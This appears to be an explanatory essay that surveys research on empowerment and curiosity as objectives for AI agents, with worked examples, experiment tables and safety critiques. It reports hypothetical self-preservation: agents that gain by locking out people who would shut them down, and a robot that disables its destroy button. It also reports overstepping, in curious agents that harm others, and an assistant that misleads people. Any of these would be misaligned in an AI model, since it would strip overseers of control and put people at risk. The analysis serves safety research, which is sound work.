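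Human interference also lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent controls a lamp with a perfect switch, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If a person shuts the agent down one time in four before it can press the switch, its empowerment falls to 0.75 bits. If the person lets it press the switch but secretly reverses the lamp one time in four, its empowerment falls to 0.19 bits, as with a faulty switch. The agent would gain 0.25 bits by locking the person out in the first case and 0.81 bits in the second. Unpredictable correction therefore lowers the agent's empowerment more than equally frequent shutdown does.

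More resources increase an agent's empowerment whenever they allow more distinguishable results. Each doubling of the number of results adds 1 bit, so an agent that maximizes empowerment gains as much from doubling a large set of options as from doubling a small one. POWER, by contrast, levels off. With uniform random rewards, going from 10 final states to 20 raises it only from 0.91 to 0.95.

People are also part of an agent's environment. Abel and colleagues proved that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, which is how much the environment responds to what the agent does. An agent therefore gains empowerment when people respond more to its actions. The measure does not distinguish between influence gained by helping people, persuading them or threatening them.

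How strongly these arguments apply depends on how empowerment is defined. An agent that looks five steps ahead has no reason to prevent a shutdown on the sixth. An agent rewarded only for effective empowerment might learn to switch itself off as one of its skills, because the result is easy to recognise. A badly chosen measure could also lead the agent to settle for a harmless source of influence, such as a screen that repeats whatever the agent types, though it would still have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging the screen.

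Experiments support only the simplest step. Agents learned to avoid lava, a predator and the enemies in Crafter. Those in Crafter also gathered materials, though their measure of empowerment favoured this. None of these worlds contained an overseer with an off switch, so resistance to human control remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by adding a character who sometimes removes the agent from a grid world and checking whether the agent blocks that character's way. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeker.

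### An agent that wants only knowledge

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) studies an ideal curious agent. The agent resembles AIXI, but it chooses the actions it expects to teach it the most instead of those it expects to bring the most reward. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter extended the idea to environments with randomness by rewarding expected information gain. They proved that their agent learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. It doesn't mistake noise for information, and it avoids traps it could never leave.

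The agent also has an advantage over reward maximisers. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau imagined a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any it chooses. A reward maximiser would use the device to show itself high rewards forever. A knowledge seeker would not use it, because made-up observations would teach it nothing about the world.

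However, an agent that seeks information is cautious only to protect its ability to gather more. Suppose it can run eleven experiments, each worth 1 bit, and one of them has an even chance of destroying the agent after yielding its bit. If the agent runs that experiment first, it can expect 6 bits in total. If it runs it last, it gets all 11, so a patient agent leaves the dangerous experiment until the end and then runs it anyway. If the experiment would instead poison a town's water and leave the agent unharmed, the agent would have no reason to delay it.

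Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter found a more general problem with exploration in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They considered agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every computable environment. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because an option it has neglected might turn out to be better. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, assuming it never reaches a situation that cannot be improved on.

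Small risks add up when an agent never stops exploring. If each experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 of them, and no chance of surviving forever. It can do better if it reduces the risk quickly enough. If successive experiments carry risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has an even chance of surviving forever. But an agent that cuts back its exploration this fast is no longer guaranteed to discover the best course of action.

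The theorem concerns agents that pursue an outside reward, and it applies to a curious agent only if curiosity makes it try everything. Orseau's agent might never touch something it strongly suspected of being a trap. But by the same reasoning, an agent that eventually tries everything in its power will also try things that irreversibly harm other people. Many theoretical results on exploration avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

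Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a person. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more from it. It aims only for a guarantee of doing about as well as its mentor, which doesn't require it to try everything. Curiosity makes this agent ask for help, but the method needs a mentor who knows which actions are dangerous.

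### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safety measure. When he launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be maximally curious and try to understand the universe. He said it would want humanity to continue because people make the universe more interesting, and that Mars is much less interesting than Earth because nobody lives there. In a November 2025 interview with the investor Nikhil Kamath, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important things for AI. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an AI has to exist to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to last and spread, and would also want to see where humanity goes.

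But being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment. Biologists find mice interesting, and laboratories keep millions of them in cages. The writer Scott Alexander raised similar objections in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

The effect on people also depends on how curiosity is defined. An AI rewarded for raw prediction error would always find people surprising, but it might prefer panic or war to ordinary life because they are harder to predict. An AI rewarded for information gain would lose interest in people as its model of them improved, and it would probably learn much more from the first thousand people it studied than from the last thousand. It would also learn more about causes by experimenting on people than by watching them, and neither reward takes into account whether they consent.

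Musk's argument gives a curious AI a reason not to wipe out humanity while it still has a lot to learn from people. But it would need only some people for that, and it would keep them in whatever conditions taught it the most. Nobody has tested the proposal. xAI's chatbot doesn't count as a test, because it is not an agent whose only reward is curiosity.

### Pointing empowerment at people

If an agent that empowers itself is dangerous, an agent that empowers people might be safe. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes this case. Cannell holds that at least one of four statements must be true:

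- Agents in realistic environments do not converge on seeking empowerment.
- An approximate drive for empowerment is not useful for a general AI.
- A general AI will not learn models of itself and others.
- An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in maximising the empowerment of others instead of its own.

Cannell rejects the first three and so accepts the fourth. On this view, a safe AI would only need to give people more power to pursue whatever they value. It wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, which are hard to describe and may change. He adds that most technical objections to the plan would also apply to a selfish AI, so whatever makes a dangerous AI possible should make a helpful one possible too.

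The list leaves out the possibility that the first three statements are all false and it could still be much harder to empower someone else than to empower oneself. An agent knows which actions it can take, but it has to infer what a person can do and knows. Byrnes raised a related problem in a comment on the essay. He understands the word "empower", but he had no idea how to answer when asked how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. An AI might likewise learn the concept from everyday examples without knowing how to apply it in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes would have researchers write down the formula themselves and train the AI on many worked examples.

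### Helpers in simple worlds

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested a helper for a simulated person trapped by heavy blocks in a grid. The helper could move the blocks but wasn't given the person's goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 paths and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The paper compared it with helpers that inferred the goal from the person's moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

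| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

The helper that inferred the person's goal was faster when it had a short, correct list of candidates. When it guessed wrong, it sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and neither made progress. The empowering helper was slower but did not need to guess the goal.

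Du and colleagues then tested a copilot for the video game Lunar Lander with 20 people. The copilot could override a player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot that had an empowerment bonus and 50 with one that didn't. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, and they reported that the bonus made the game easier. The copilot helped mostly by slowing and steadying the lander.

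The lander results are weaker evidence for empowerment than the grid results. The bonus measured how widely the lander's position varied after ten random sequences of controls, which is a rough substitute for empowerment. Both copilots also received a reward for landing, and the bonus had a weight of only 0.001. With too much weight on the bonus, the copilot overrode the player and hovered in the air.

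*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) rewarded a helper for the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The helper can estimate this by watching the leader, whereas estimating full empowerment requires knowing which actions the leader has available. In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader. In another, the leader's goal lay at the end of a narrow corridor. Helpers that looked far enough ahead kept out of the way, but some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance because the leader would have few options inside.

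Franzmeyer and colleagues also used a game in which two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With their helper, the leader collected almost as many apples as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because they got feedback at every step. For both games, the researchers used a simpler measure, the randomness of the leader's next move. This works if the leader is choosing only between good options, but a leader with no idea what to do would also score highly.

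Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, rewarded a helper for the person's effective empowerment, which it estimated by comparing two predictors, much as Song and colleagues later did for language models. Under certain assumptions, Myers and colleagues proved that

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × the person's average reward,

where β measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. Like the bound that Ji and colleagues proved, this guarantees only a minimum reward. The proof requires a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and goals spread evenly over all states.

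They tested the helper in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the part of the person.

| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

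The new method did best in all three kitchens. The older methods were weak baselines, because neither did clearly better than a helper that moved at random. The new method raised the score by 21% to 40% compared with the random helper.

### An assistant that stops at the right point

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They argue that the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice, because words that anyone could have predicted carry little information. They use a language model to estimate how likely each continuation of an existing program is, then train the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

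Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, each given the ones before it. The running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.8, the example ends after two pieces.

In a blinded study, 18 people solved programming problems with this assistant and with an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, at a time. 78% preferred the trained version. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. The trained version also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. In tests with a simulated programmer, the success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with a conventionally trained one.

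These results show that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. They are weaker evidence about empowerment, because the method measures how predictable the programmer's next words are, not how much those words affect the finished program. A random choice between two equivalent variable names is unpredictable but gives the programmer no useful control. The threshold in the human study was also only about 0.06, so the assistant could continue well past the point where the programmer might have written something else.

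### Saving options and never using them

People often want to use up their options to get other things they value. Byrnes objects that an AI trying to empower him would aim for him to accumulate resources without ever using them. It might also try to make him want this. The AI could make him better off by earning money for him, but making him hungrier for power might increase his influence just as much while causing him to lose what he cared about.

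Cannell accepts part of this objection, which is why the essay's title says "almost". He suggests giving the AI the same discount rate as the person, or using learned human values for the near future and empowerment only for the distant future. He also expects that a very capable AI could produce wealth more effectively itself than by brainwashing a person into someone who could. But this would give the AI no reason to avoid brainwashing if it took little effort. Cannell expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to change over time. Byrnes answers that those values determine whether a future is worth having.

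An empowering AI may also block decisions that narrow a person's options, as the hovering copilot and the helper that blocked the corridor did. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but they wouldn't want an assistant to stand in their way. A defender can blame the hovering on a short horizon, since a lander that never lands eventually runs out of fuel. A longer horizon would fix the hovering, but it would also give the AI more reason to make people save.

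Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with a measure of how many goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would reach it if they had it, reduced for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)², summed over all possible goals.

The measure gives 1 bit for two goals that a person is certain to achieve, and 0 bits for four goals with a 50% chance each. An AI copilot that kept the aircraft hovering forever would score badly, because nobody who wanted to land could do so. To use the measure, the AI needs a model of how people act on each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal a person has.

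### Mistakes, pauses and off switches

Greater power also lets people make bigger mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly accounts for this because it uses the person's actual chance of success. Suppose an AI decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. Under their assumptions, the measure is highest at e^β − 1 options, where β again measures reliability. With β at 3, that is about 19 options, and the person would pick the one they wanted only 53% of the time, compared with 83% if they had five. Using the measure therefore limits the number of options, but still allows many mistakes in exchange for variety.

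The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one example, where people give the wrong answer 10% of the time and lose little by waiting, the AI asks once before it obeys. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to give a person the means of self-harm only if it estimated that the person was very unlikely to use them for that purpose, but they have not proved this.

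Heitzig and Potham's most important result for safety concerns a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. If a person has more power with the robot's help than without it, the robot will usually disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently take away that extra power. It will usually let people pause it, unless it expects them to do so too often or they depend on it too much. The robot therefore tends to preserve itself even though it values only human power, and this tendency grows stronger as people come to rely on it. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. The analysis is theoretical, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws in it.

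Cannell thinks an AI needs to accept correction only if its objective is wrong to begin with. But its designers would need a way to find out whether the objective was wrong. He admits they couldn't tell from the AI's early behaviour, because both an altruistic and a selfish AI would first gather knowledge and resources. He suggests testing AIs in closed simulations and examining their internal workings.

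### Helping one person at another's cost

An assistant may also take power from one person to give it to another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

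| The assistant can | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant could harm the bystander without having a motive to do so. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them wouldn't help the user. The two assistants differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred a goal treated the bystander as an obstacle, while the other expected random movement and planned around it. The figures measure how often bystanders lost influence, but not how much they lost.

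A partial remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

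A simple sum can favour very unequal outcomes. If one person has 3 bits and another has none, the total is higher than if each has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham instead combine the power of different people as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people,

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ at 1, the equal outcome scores 0 and the unequal one −0.17. No gain to the first person, however large, could make up for the second person's loss of their only bit. This settles the trade-off, but only because the designer chose a rule that strongly favours equality. The designer also has to decide who counts as a person.

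### Penalising an agent's own empowerment

Designers could instead subtract the agent's own empowerment from its reward, giving it a reason not to gather influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses this idea and points out that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control things, not how much its actions matter. A button that can cut off power to a million homes counts as only 1 bit of empowerment because it has two possible results. The penalty could also have perverse effects, such as leading an agent to break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

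Suppose a hospital robot earns 10 points for delivering medicine and loses 2 points for each bit of empowerment it gains. To make the delivery, it needs a master key to 1,024 rooms. The key would give it 10 bits and lose it 20 points, so it doesn't deliver the medicine. If the delivery instead required access to the button that controls the power supply, the robot would gain only one bit and lose 2 points, so it would go ahead. A stronger penalty would keep it away from the button, but would also stop it from doing more of its useful work and might even make it switch itself off at the first opportunity.

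Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a milder penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their agent loses reward when an action raises or lowers its ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. This gives the agent less reason to break the vase and lets it keep the abilities it already has. It still loses reward for picking up the master key or learning a widely useful skill, so a strong penalty would discourage most self-improvement.
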